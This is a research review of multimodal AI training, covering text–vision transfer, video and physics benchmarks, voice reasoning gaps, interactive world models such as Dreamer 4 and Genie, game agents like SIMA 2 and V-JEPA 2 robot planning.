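Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. They measured perplexity, a form of loss in which lower is better. Adding video without captions slightly improved perplexity on web text like that used in training, but slightly worsened it on an unfamiliar collection of notes. Adding captioned images led to worse perplexity than adding video. The researchers attribute this to the captions, whose language differs from ordinary web text.

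The comparison was about as close with more compute. At 10²¹ FLOP, an ordinary multimodal network had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only one. With mixtures of experts, the multimodal network did slightly worse, at 12.3 against 12.0. Visual data did little harm to text performance, which matters to a developer who wants both, but it didn't improve it much either.

Benchmark results are similar. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched training runs with and without the visual content, at several model sizes. The average score across 15 text benchmarks was nearly the same, although the models trained with images did better on coding, commonsense and general understanding. Those gains were therefore either small or offset by lower scores in mathematics, logic or knowledge. This is the most direct test here of whether training with images helps a model reason in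 text, and any benefit was limited to some types of task.

A stranger result comes from *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of images, then varied how complicated the images were. Compared with a model that had only the text, perplexity changed as follows:

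| Images added to the text | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain colored backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

A plain red square, which contains no information about language, helped more than photographs of the real world, so the improvement didn't come from knowledge of how the world looks. A lower text loss after adding pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something from them. The effects are also small. In longer runs by the same researchers, perplexity was usually around 16, so a change of 0.2 is little more than 1%.

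The network's design mattered as much as the images. In the runs above, text and images had separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually, but shared the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other. When the two modalities shared everything, the same plain backgrounds worsened text perplexity by 0.272. Some of the competition that earlier studies observed may therefore have come from their network designs.

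The Meta and Oxford team also held the text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images. Language scores fell slightly. When they added image generation instead, the scores fluctuated without a trend. The team suggests that a much larger model might learn to use image generation as an internal simulator and reason better as a result, but their experiments have not yet shown this.

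### Does text build visual ability?

Transfer from text to vision is easier to find. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text alone, then attached a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into tokens. Every model got the same short training on images, so any difference in visual ability between two models had to come from the text stage.

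Models trained on more text generally did better on 16 visual benchmarks. In models with 3 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, visual performance improved as the share of reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) rose to about 75% of the mixture. Visual text, which describes how things look, helped at first, but its benefit soon leveled off. The best blend had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text and averaged 32.7% on the benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for a blend with 50% reasoning text and 5% visual text.

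A more practical set of mixtures produced a smaller effect. Shifting the text from literature and general web pages toward code and mathematics raised the visual average from 32.4% to 33.3% and lowered the language average from 53.0% to 52.7%. Han and colleagues used a single random seed, so chance could account for some of these differences. The improvement on tasks that needed reasoning was more convincing because it appeared with three different vision encoders.

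Training on text seems to improve a model's reasoning about images more than its perception of them. Perception depended more on the encoder and the later training on images. Removing the perception exercises from that training lowered scores most on reading text and charts. Visual benchmarks can also overstate perception, since Han and colleagues found that models could guess the answers to some questions from what they had learned from text.

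Later experiments from Meta and Oxford also found that training on more text improved visual abilities. With visual data held at 50 billion tokens, adding up to 200 billion tokens of text raised scores in every category of visual benchmark. It also improved image generation, even when the model had no written prompt to follow. In models with 13.5 billion parameters, the researchers raised text from 50% to 70% of the training mix and cut image generation from 25% to 5%. The model trained on less image generation followed prompts slightly better, scoring 0.482 instead of 0.467 on one test.

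Tong and colleagues found that training a model on mixed data could help more than training it on the same amount of data from one task. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion of text, video or captioned images. All the mixed models beat the one trained only on image questions. Video without captions helped too, so text isn't the only source of useful transfer. Video was the most useful addition for predicting what a moving camera would see next.

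How much text training helps speech models varies. Cuervo and Marxer cite an earlier comparison of two speech models with 1.3 billion parameters, in which the one initialized from a text model scored 57.1% on grammar and the one trained from scratch scored 56.5%. On choosing story endings, a model trained on both speech and text scored 61.0%, compared with 56.7% for Cuervo and Marxer's best speech-only model, but it was also larger and trained on different data.

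These experiments favor the absorption view over the idea that another modality will replace language as the main source of general ability. Text data improved visual performance more reliably than visual data improved text performance. But most of the evidence concerns still images and models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is a weaker guide to what a very large model could learn from video.

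They also suggest that adding vision to a finished language model has limits. The Meta and Oxford team kept the total at a trillion training tokens and found that visual scores fell the longer they trained on text before introducing images. Models that were given images later directed less of their attention to the image and relied more on the surrounding text. At 13.5 billion parameters, the visual average was 41.4% with early introduction and 40.7% with late introduction, a modest difference.

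*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) seems to report the opposite result, that late introduction favors vision and early introduction preserves text. But the advantage for vision was a lower loss, which the paper found did not lead to better scores on vision benchmarks.

### What a falling video loss can show

Developers can use loss curves to plan training. Shukor and colleagues fitted their formula to smaller models and predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model to within about 0.6% on average. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) applies the same method to video generators with between a million and 9 billion parameters, trained on up to 5,500 hours of driving. The researchers used the fitted laws to decide how to train the largest model, which set a new record among open models for generating driving video. Driving footage is expensive to collect,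 so developers benefit from knowing how to use a fixed supply.

You can't tell from a smooth loss curve what a model has learned, because the loss is an average over everything in the clip. In Henighan and colleagues' video data, each frame had 256 tokens. If a ball takes up four of them, it accounts for under 2% of the predictions in the average. A model could lower its loss for a long time by getting better at predicting leaves, carpets and shadows, while still predicting that balls pass through tables.

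Models can also improve when the loss barely changes. Henighan and colleagues further trained their image generators to name the object in a picture. Larger models made fewer mistakes, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. The last small reductions in loss may have contained much of the useful information, so a flattening curve doesn't prove that models have nothing more to learn from a modality.

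A change to training can help loss and hurt ability, or the reverse. When Cuervo and Marxer packed more speech into each token, loss improved faster with compute, but language scores improved more slowly, and the score on story endings seemed not to improve at all. In the Meta and Oxford experiment that cut image generation to 5% of the training data, image-generation loss got slightly worse, but the model followed prompts better.

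Researchers therefore have to test video models for the ability itself. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) trains models from scratch on a fixed task to see how scale affects the prediction of hidden states, the facts about a scene that the picture doesn't show directly. *YoCausal* (2026) compares existing video models on their grasp of cause and effect and finds a correlation of 0.70 between a model's rank and its number of parameters. Scale seems to help, but not reliably. On one of the tests, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 56%, an earlier 2-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 59%, and people scored 79%.

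## Tests of what image, video and voice models can do

Some tests of finished models check whether video models are becoming general-purpose, as language models did. Others measure how much of its reasoning ability a model keeps when it has to work in pictures or speech.

### Video models as general vision systems

A few years ago, developers built separate language models for translation, summaries and answering questions. Large language models replaced most of them because a user could describe any of these tasks in a prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that computer vision is about to make the same shift. It still relies on specialized models for tasks such as outlining the objects in a photograph and detecting edges. They argue that video generators could replace these models because developers train video generators in much the same way as language models, on web-scale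 data and with the broad goal of continuing whatever came before.

To test this, the researchers gave Google's Veo models a picture to use as the video's first frame and a written instruction. For edge detection, they asked for a video in which every edge turns into a black outline and the objects then fade away. This leaves an edge map, which specialized software normally produces. They generated 18,384 videos, trying 62 tasks informally with 12 attempts at each and measuring performance systematically on seven. The tasks ranged from sharpening a blurred photograph to rolling a burrito, and developers had trained Veo specifically for almost none of them.

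Veo 3 also improved on Veo 2 on tasks other than mazes. One task was to line up all the animals in a picture so that software could count them. Veo 2 did about as well as chance, while Veo 3 got the number right at least once in ten attempts for up to 93% of the pictures. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could apply a change of color or size to a new object, but it did worse than chance when the change was a rotation or a reflection.

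Specialized models still did better. On edge detection, Veo 3's best attempt out of ten scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.90 for a specialized model. Part of the gap arose because Veo 3 traced leaves and tire treads that the human annotators had skipped. Small changes to the prompt also affected its results. Veo 3 outlined objects better on a green background than on a white one, perhaps because its training videos contained many green screens. On a task of completing a symmetrical pattern, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by as much as 64 percentage points.

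Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a lower bound on what Veo can do. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but the scores overstate how useful Veo is to an ordinary user, who doesn't know the best prompt in advance and has to pick the one good video out of ten.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, tested the same model and reached a less favorable conclusion. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, covers 12 kinds of visual reasoning, including geometry, physics, counting and reading charts. Five specialists chose the problems and wrote prompts that didn't hint at the answer. For each problem, the researchers generated six videos and recorded the share that succeeded.

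Veo 3 could find a handbag that stood out from its surroundings, but not a tiny object in a cluttered scene, even when the prompt included its location. It could follow a short path with few turns, but on longer routes with many branches it took wrong turns and jumped from place to place. When told to follow an exact sequence of steps across a grid, it drifted toward an eye-catching square in the middle. When it folded flat shapes into solids, the sides often ended up misaligned or passed through each other. Guo and colleagues concluded that video models were not yet reliable reasoners on their own, but might be useful alongside a model built for reasoning.

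The two studies disagree more about what should count as success than about Veo 3. Wiedemer's team took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had an ability, and was impressed by how many it had. Guo's team wanted the model to reliably solve problems with several steps. Early language models also had many abilities but were unreliable, so the results are compatible with the predicted takeover of computer vision, though they don't show how long it would take.

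### Physical understanding

A video model has to get physics right before anyone can use it to plan actions in the real world. An early approach was to test models on simulated scenes whose rules the researchers had set, as in a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues. Physics-IQ, a 2025 benchmark, uses real experiments instead. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark works and where it goes wrong.

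Physics-IQ uses recordings of 66 experiments, such as a ball knocking over dominoes, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. A model sees the start of the scene and generates the next five seconds. Software compares this with the real recording, checking where things moved, when and how much, and how closely the pixels match. Two real takes never match perfectly, so their similarity counts as a perfect score. If the regions of movement in the two real takes overlap by 0.8, and those in the generated video and the first take overlap by 0.4, the model scores 0.5 on that measure. The best-known finding from the original benchmark was that models that produced realistic-looking videos did not reliably score higher for physical understanding.

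The audit by Rädsch and colleagues found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling toward a rubber duck but omitted its speed, so a model could reasonably generate a ball that stopped short. Fifty-nine videos, including some of those with unclear prompts, contained movement unrelated to the experiment. When the researchers fixed these problems, changed the scoring and retested six models, the order reversed for 4 of the 15 pairs, and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. They also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A trend drawn from commercial video models may therefore partly reflect changes in how a company runs them.

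Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, avoid the need for a matching real video by measuring quantities inside the generated one. If someone throws a ball at 45 degrees with speed *v*, and gravity is *g*, its maximum height *H* and the distance *R* at which it lands are

*H* = *v*² / 4*g* and *R* = *v*² / *g*, so *H* / *R* = 1/4

The speed and gravity cancel out, so the researchers can measure both lengths in pixels and check the ratio without knowing the scene's intended scale. Other tasks also use ratios. For example, two pendulums of equal length should have a period ratio of 1, even if one carries a heavier weight.

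The benchmark has 40 such tasks. Each video gets a consistency score *C* for whether its objects stay recognizable and continuous, and a physics score *P*, both out of 100. The total is 0.15*C* + 0.85*P*, but the physics part counts only if *C* is at least 80. A perfectly smooth video with completely wrong physics therefore scores 15. Among eight models, Seedance 2.5 did best with an average of 57.8, and the weakest scored 18.8. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

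| Task | Best of eight models | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Water settling in connected vessels | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| Light reflecting off a mirror | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| A falling object | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Two equal masses colliding | 26.1 | 5.0 |
| Water level as ice with a stone inside melts | 15.0 | 0.0 |

Falling objects are common in video, and every falling-object clip passed the consistency check. The models had learned what a fall looks like, but not how quickly it should speed up. Seedance got the task with plain floating ice almost entirely right, where the water level should stay the same as the ice melts. But it scored zero for physics when the ice contained a stone, in which case the level should drop as the stone sinks. A model that had only learned to keep the water level constant would produce the same results.

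Gao and colleagues checked their measurements on animations with correct physics, which scored 97.5 on average. When ranking pairs of videos, their software agreed with a human rater 52% of the time, but human raters agreed with each other only 57% of the time. Gao and colleagues tested no Google model, so their scores can't be compared with the results for Veo.

Researchers have not settled whether video models learn physical laws or replay familiar sights, according to *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark designed to test this. The results for falling objects and ice look more like replay, although a model could also have learned a law and applied it badly. The difference rarely matters to a filmmaker, but it matters a great deal to anyone who expects video to teach AI how the physical world works, because a model that replays familiar sights will fail in new situations.

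### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given three addresses rewritten in a company's format, a model will rewrite a fourth the same way. Hochlehnert and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the Veo study, tested for this ability in Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5.

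They needed a task that the models were unlikely to have met in training, so they invented a way to scramble colors. A digital picture stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (*r*, *g* and *b*) between 0 and 255. The scramble replaces them with

*r*′ = 255 − *b*
*g*′ = *g*
*b*′ = (*r* + 128) mod 256

where "mod 256" means subtracting 256 from any result above 255. A grass-green pixel with the values (60, 140, 40) becomes (215, 140, 188), which is a shade of pink.

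The prompt always described this rule in full and included a photograph to change. The researchers varied the number of examples, which came from other photographs. They compared the model's picture with the correct one and expressed the error as a percentage of the error from leaving the photograph alone. With the written rule but no examples, Omni did about as badly as if it had changed nothing.

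The ability doesn't depend on a single prompt layout. The researchers repeated the test in 32 formats, some with the examples as separate files and others with them as tiles in a grid or successive parts of one video. With still images, one example gave a lower error than none in 31 of the 32 formats, and four examples gave a lower error than one in 28. With moving clips, four examples gave a lower error than one in only 20.

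There is less reason to think the model worked out the rule from the examples. An example that showed only the finished picture helped nearly as much as a before-and-after pair. A finished picture shows what kind of colors the answer should have, but the model has to guess the original colors. Adding more examples also helped only modestly. In the main experiment, each doubling of their number cut the error by about 6%, so eight examples would leave it about 17% lower than one.

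Making several attempts and keeping the best one also reduced the error, and it helped more when the prompt contained more examples. The measured benefit is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best attempt by comparing each one with the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't have.

Examples also helped on standard vision tasks, where much of the difficulty was explaining the desired output in words. To show which way each surface in a scene faces, for instance, a model has to use a particular color for each direction, and one picture conveys the code better than a paragraph would. Omni's errors on three tasks were still far above those of specialized models:

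| Task | Omni's error without examples | With examples | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 83% | 62% (one example) | 9–11% |
| Marking a person's joints | 62% | 49% (five examples) | under 10% |
| Showing which way surfaces face | 55° | 46° (five examples) | 13–25° |

The last row corrects for use of the wrong color code. The specialized models' results for joints and surfaces come from different test sets, so those comparisons are approximate.

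Gains on visual reasoning were smaller and less consistent. On large mazes, Omni's improvement over using no examples was statistically clear only once it had five. For videos of a ball rolling down planks into one of three containers, two or three examples worked best. More examples made the results worse because the models began to blend the layouts of different scenes. In one video, Omni's ball landed in the right container but moved at the wrong speed, much like the falling objects in the physics tests.

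Hochlehnert and colleagues compare their result with GPT-3 because they see the same sequence of steps in language and vision. OpenAI had to fine-tune GPT-1 for each task. GPT-2 could attempt some tasks from instructions alone, and GPT-3 could also learn from examples in the prompt. In vision, researchers first fine-tuned image and video generators for particular tasks, then found that Veo 3 could follow instructions for new ones, and have now found that examples help too. GPT-3, too, gained a lot from the first example, because it made the expected format clear.

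The comparison doesn't isolate what language may contribute. Omni and Seedance take in text and images as well as video, and Hochlehnert and colleagues don't know whether a model trained only on video would learn from examples. If the ability depends on what these models learned from text, it is better evidence for the absorption view than for video as a separate route to general intelligence. The study covers only two finished models, so it can't show whether the ability grows with scale, which matters most for forecasting.

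Reaching the same stage as GPT-3 also doesn't guarantee that video models will progress as language models did. Wiedemer and colleagues liken Veo 3 to a language model before further training in following instructions, and expect such training to help. They may be right, but many visual tasks still need human judges. Cost is another obstacle. In the fall of 2026, a minute of generated video cost $9.64 with Omni and $40.82 with Seedance, and capable specialized models were already available for many of the same tasks.

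### Drawing as an aid to reasoning

People often solve spatial problems by sketching them, and some AI models can now generate pictures partway through their reasoning. If doing so improved their reasoning, image generation would contribute to general ability as well as illustration.

*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on leading models with five kinds of puzzle that are easy to picture but hard to put into words. In one, the model has to move cars out of the way so a red car can leave a crowded parking lot. The cars stand at odd angles, so the model can't just write the layout down as a grid. In another, someone folds a sheet of paper and punches a hole in it, and the model has to pick out the pattern of holes in the unfolded sheet. Each puzzle has five difficulty levels, set by the number of steps.

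Gemini 3 did best when it reasoned only in text, and the related model that generated pictures along the way often did worse. The same was true of Gemini 2.5. No model beat chance at the hardest level. On the parking puzzle, the video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 did not beat chance at any level, even though the scoring ignored minor visual flaws. Models that reasoned with internal visual tokens instead of finished pictures did better at some of the easier levels, but most of that advantage seems to have come from extra training on the puzzle, since training in text alone had a similar effect.

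To find the cause, the researchers then gave the models correct pictures of each step. Scores rose on every puzzle, so faulty drawings had been part of the problem, and the faults accumulated over several steps. But on most puzzles the models still made poor use of the correct pictures. They did much better when the researchers described the parking lot in writing, with coordinates for every car. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 then matched five human volunteers, all doctoral students, although a person would find it very tedious to work out possible collisions from a list of numbers.

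This suggests that the models could already reason well enough to solve the parking puzzle but had trouble reading it from the picture. Combining better perception with a language model's existing reasoning may therefore help more than better drawing. The test is limited because it compared related models instead of one model with and without drawing, and because those models date from around 2025. Zeller and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which generated images helped inconsistently.

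In the Veo study, however, Veo 3 solved the largest mazes, with nine squares on each side, better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it received them as text. Gemini did better on small mazes. This hints that working in pictures may help when a written description becomes long and hard to follow.

### Asking the same question by voice and by text

Researchers have also tested whether models reason as well when a question is spoken instead of typed. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, adapted 2,931 questions from existing text benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and plain facts. They rewrote the questions so that they could be read aloud, turned them into speech with a synthetic voice, and tested 12 voice systems. The percentages below are correct answers, and the average covers five kinds of question:

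| System | Mathematics | Facts | Average | Seconds until the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text, low reasoning effort | 74.8% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4% | 37.5% | 16.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1% | 27.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 with a separate narrator, voice | 59.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 10.5 |

The headline result, a drop from 74.8% to 6.1% in mathematics, compares two different models. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o, an older text model that starts answering after about a second, scored only four points more than OpenAI's voice system. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how much the models reason before answering, and much less from the use of speech.

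Latency, the delay before a reply begins, helps explain why voice systems reason so little. A text model can work through a problem and correct its mistakes before the user sees anything. In conversation, a few seconds of silence are awkward, so developers build voice systems to start talking quickly. A voice system can't take back what it has already said, and an early mistake carries over into the rest of the answer. None of the voice systems that began speaking within 1.5 seconds averaged more than 11%.

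Giving a voice model more time to think doesn't necessarily improve its answers. The thinking mode of Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, increased its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%, presumably because it couldn't reason well enough to use the extra time. Lin and colleagues also built a system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster language model turned it into speech. This system closed about three-quarters of the gap in mathematics, but it failed almost completely on questions that required the exact wording of a long document, because the faster model paraphrased.

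The hybrid system that Lin and colleagues built suggests that much of the remaining gap is an engineering problem, though they take the gap as a sign of a basic conflict between speaking in real time and reasoning carefully. Nearly all of the system's 10.5-second delay came from transcribing the question, a step that faster software could shorten. Replacing GPT-5 with a better text model would improve the system's reasoning, so voice products would advance largely because language models did.

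Newer experiments avoid comparing different models by giving the same model the same questions in spoken and written form. All four speech models in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) scored lower on the spoken questions. They answered in text both times, so pressure to start talking can't explain the difference. Models also seem to do worse when they have to extract a problem from sound, just as the puzzle-solving models did with pictures.

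That loss is larger on harder questions. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that the average gap for the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was 3.1% on mostly easier tests but 19.7% on tests that needed more reasoning. It also introduces TextPro-SLM, a speech model of similar size that reduced the gap on the easier tests to 0.7% and had the smallest gap of the models compared on the harder ones. The loss from speaking to a model therefore depends partly on how developers connect speech to the language model.

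## Experiments with generated worlds, games and robots

An interactive world model takes a player's or robot's actions as input while it runs, so an AI agent could practice inside one before playing a real game or working in a real kitchen.

### How a model generates the next frame

When a player presses a key, the model has a fraction of a second to produce a picture that fits both the key and what was on screen before. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, explain how Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 does this for the building game Minecraft. It compresses each frame into a set of numbers *z*, then draws the next frame's numbers from a probability distribution that depends on the earlier frames and the player's actions *a*:

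*z*ₜ₊₁ ~ *P*(*z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

To teach the model this distribution, the researchers mix recorded frames with random noise:

noisy frame = (1 − *τ*) × noise + *τ* × *z*

At *τ* = 0 the frame is all noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is clean. The network receives the noisy frame, along with the earlier frames and actions, and learns to recover the clean one. During play it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in four steps, while most models of this type need 64 or more. A decoder then turns the numbers back into a picture. One data-center chip can generate 21 frames a second, slightly more than Minecraft's 20.

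Each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next, so small mistakes can build up. Hafner and colleagues reduce this by adding a little noise to the past frames, which makes the model less sensitive to its own errors. Dreamer 4's memory is also limited to the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. If a player turns away from a house for longer than that, the model has no record of the house and has to generate a new one.

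Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a world from a written description and isn't tied to one game. It runs at 24 frames a second in 720p, and its memory extends back up to a minute, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Its controls are simpler than Minecraft's, with camera movement and one general "interact" button.

Its successor, Genie 4, came out in October 2026 and builds on the video model Gemini Omni. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the main additions. Genie 4 generates sound and speech, and the user can change the weather or add a character by typing a request while the world is running. When the user asks for a complicated event, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the task into steps, monitors the scene and adjusts the steps if the user interferes.

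It is unclear how much longer Genie 4's worlds last than Genie 3's. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, but The Decoder had reported "multiple minutes" for Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page puts continuous interaction at around a minute and says that objects and details drift as a session goes on. It gives no resolution. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Google researchers compare today's world models to language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. The worlds are promising demonstrations, but a minute or two is short for most games and household jobs.

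### Pixels, geometry and abstract descriptions

Genie and Dreamer 4 both make predictions they can turn back into pixels. Other systems generate the three-dimensional structure of a scene, and ordinary graphics software then draws it from the viewer's position. A chair behind the viewer stays where it is because the computer has stored its position. But stored geometry doesn't move by itself. Google's *Project Genie* contrasts "static 3D snapshots" with Genie 3, which generates the path ahead as the user moves.

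LeCun's JEPA models predict only an abstract description of what comes next. They produce no video to watch, so they can't be used for entertainment, but they could still be used to control a robot. Dreamer 4 falls between JEPA and models that generate video. Its agent practices on compressed numerical representations of frames and doesn't need the images, but those representations have to contain enough detail to redraw the whole frame.

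### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Finding a diamond in Minecraft is a standard test for agents because it requires a long sequence of tasks. The player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that the Dreamer 3 system found diamonds without any human data by playing for 100 million steps.

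A robot that learned by trial and error on that scale would cause a lot of damage. Hafner and colleagues therefore gave Dreamer 4 only recordings of 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, including the actions they took. The system learned to predict the recordings, then to imitate the players, and finally practiced by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, without playing the real game at any point in training.

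The agent then played 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them and found diamonds in 0.7%, or seven games. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds. OpenAI's older agent VPT had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube footage, about 100 times as much as the first agent, and mostly got no further than making sticks.

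Practice in a generated world therefore carried over to the real game, at least when both were Minecraft. The comparison with Gemma 3 is one of the few that directly test learning from video against starting from a model trained on text and images. The video-trained agent did better even before the practice stage. But the world model had trained on all the recordings, while the Gemma agent trained only on the parts relevant to the tasks, and the test rewarded knowledge of a single game.

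The most useful result for robotics may be that few of the recordings needed to include actions. A model trained on all the video, but with actions for only 100 hours of it, gained 85% of the benefit of having every action on one measure of picture accuracy and all of it on another. In a separate test, the researchers included actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model still gained 76% to 80% of the full benefit in two very different-looking regions, for which the training video had no actions. If this holds outside Minecraft, a model could learn most of how the world works from ordinary video and would need only a small amount of expensive data with actions.

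### A language model in unfamiliar games

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team taught a language model to play games. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini that already handled images. They trained it first on recordings of people playing in ten environments, including No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, and then with reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would.

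SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the games it had trained on. In two games it had never played, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. It completed at least one task in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who played games but had never tried these two succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of tasks in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing people with the agent, because people failed mostly by running out of time and the agent failed mostly by exploring badly.

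SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French or German, although all its game training was in English. When told to go to the house the color of a ripe tomato, it inferred that it should look for a red one. SIMA 1 had learned its language only from descriptions of gameplay, so these abilities must have come from Gemini. But language ability alone was not enough to play well. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%.

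The experiment also gives some evidence on whether learning to act improves general reasoning. The team tested SIMA 2 on coding, mathematics and science, and compared its scores with those of the Gemini model without game training:

| Test | Change after learning from recordings | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
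| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team calls the losses modest, but they seem larger than that in mathematics and science. The model kept most of its reasoning ability, but learning hundreds of in-game skills did not raise its scores. This was a short extra round of training on a small model, so it can't rule out a benefit from mixing gameplay into training from the start.

SIMA 2 also practiced inside Genie 3, on tasks in city scenes such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Gemini scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. Scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural scenes where it had not practiced, such as walking to a red mushroom. This is the most direct evidence that skills from one generated world can carry over to another. But most of the tasks tested navigation, and Genie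 generated all the scenes, so the results don't show that these skills would carry over to a robot in a real forest.

In ASKA, repeated practice took SIMA 2 from success on under a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to success on all of them, with a higher average score than experienced players. The scoring has a weakness too. Gemini did it both in training and in this test, so some of the gain could come from learning to do what Gemini scores highly. But at least part of the improvement was real, because when the team guided the improved agent through the real game by hand, it built a shelter within an hour, which SIMA 2 had not done before the practice.

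### Generated games and programmed games

AI can make a game for people to play by generating the frames directly, or a language model can write the game's program. A programmed game stores facts in memory, for example the number of planks a player has, and changes them only when a rule applies. A frame generator has only pictures of the planks, not a stored number. In Dreamer 4's version of Minecraft, items in the player's inventory sometimes became unclear or changed over time.

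Hafner and colleagues tested how well generated Minecraft works as a game by having a person attempt 16 tasks in it, such as digging a pit and riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4, five in the larger version of a rival model called Oasis and none in another called Lucid. Building was difficult in Oasis because the model filled in large structures that nobody had built after the player placed a few blocks. Google DeepMind says that Genie 4 often renders text correctly only when the wording is in the description of the world, and that it struggles when several characters interact.

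A game that lasts for hours and keeps score needs reliable memory, which frame generators lack. Code also takes less computing power to run. A finished program can run on the player's own computer, whereas Dreamer 4 occupied a data-center chip to show one player a 640-by-360-pixel picture. Code is easier to correct too, because a programmer can fix a jump that is too high by changing one number.

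Frame generation has the advantage when the rules are hard to write down. One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 describes a river of pink satin billowing through a meadow. Programming cloth to move like that takes a lot of work, but a model trained on enough video of cloth can imitate it. A game could also combine the two methods, using code for the rules and the score and a world model for the scenery. Genie 4 takes a small step toward this when Gemini plans its events. For now, the absorption view fits games better than the idea that frame generators will replace programming, since any improvement in a language model's coding also improves the games it can write.

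### Planning a robot's movements

Robots are a harder test of world models because a prediction can look right and still make the gripper miss. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested whether training mostly on passive video could prepare a model to control a robot. They first trained the model on a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video with a record of the arm's movements.

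To choose a movement, the system compares its prediction with a picture of the goal:

*E*(*a*) = | Pred(*s*, *a*) − *s*_goal |

Here *s* describes the current camera image, *s*_goal describes the goal image, and *E* is the distance the model predicts between the two after action *a*. The system tries 800 random actions in its predictor, keeps the best ones, and tries 800 more that resemble them. After ten rounds it carries out the best action, takes a new camera image and starts over. Each movement covers at most about 13 centimeters.

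The researchers tested this on arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that had learned to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements and had further training on the full collection from which the 62 hours came. Each success rate is an average over ten trials in each lab:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a target | 100% | 100% |
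| Grasping a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasping a box | 0% | 25% |
| Picking up a cup and placing it | 15% | 80% |
| Picking up a box and placing it | 10% | 65% |

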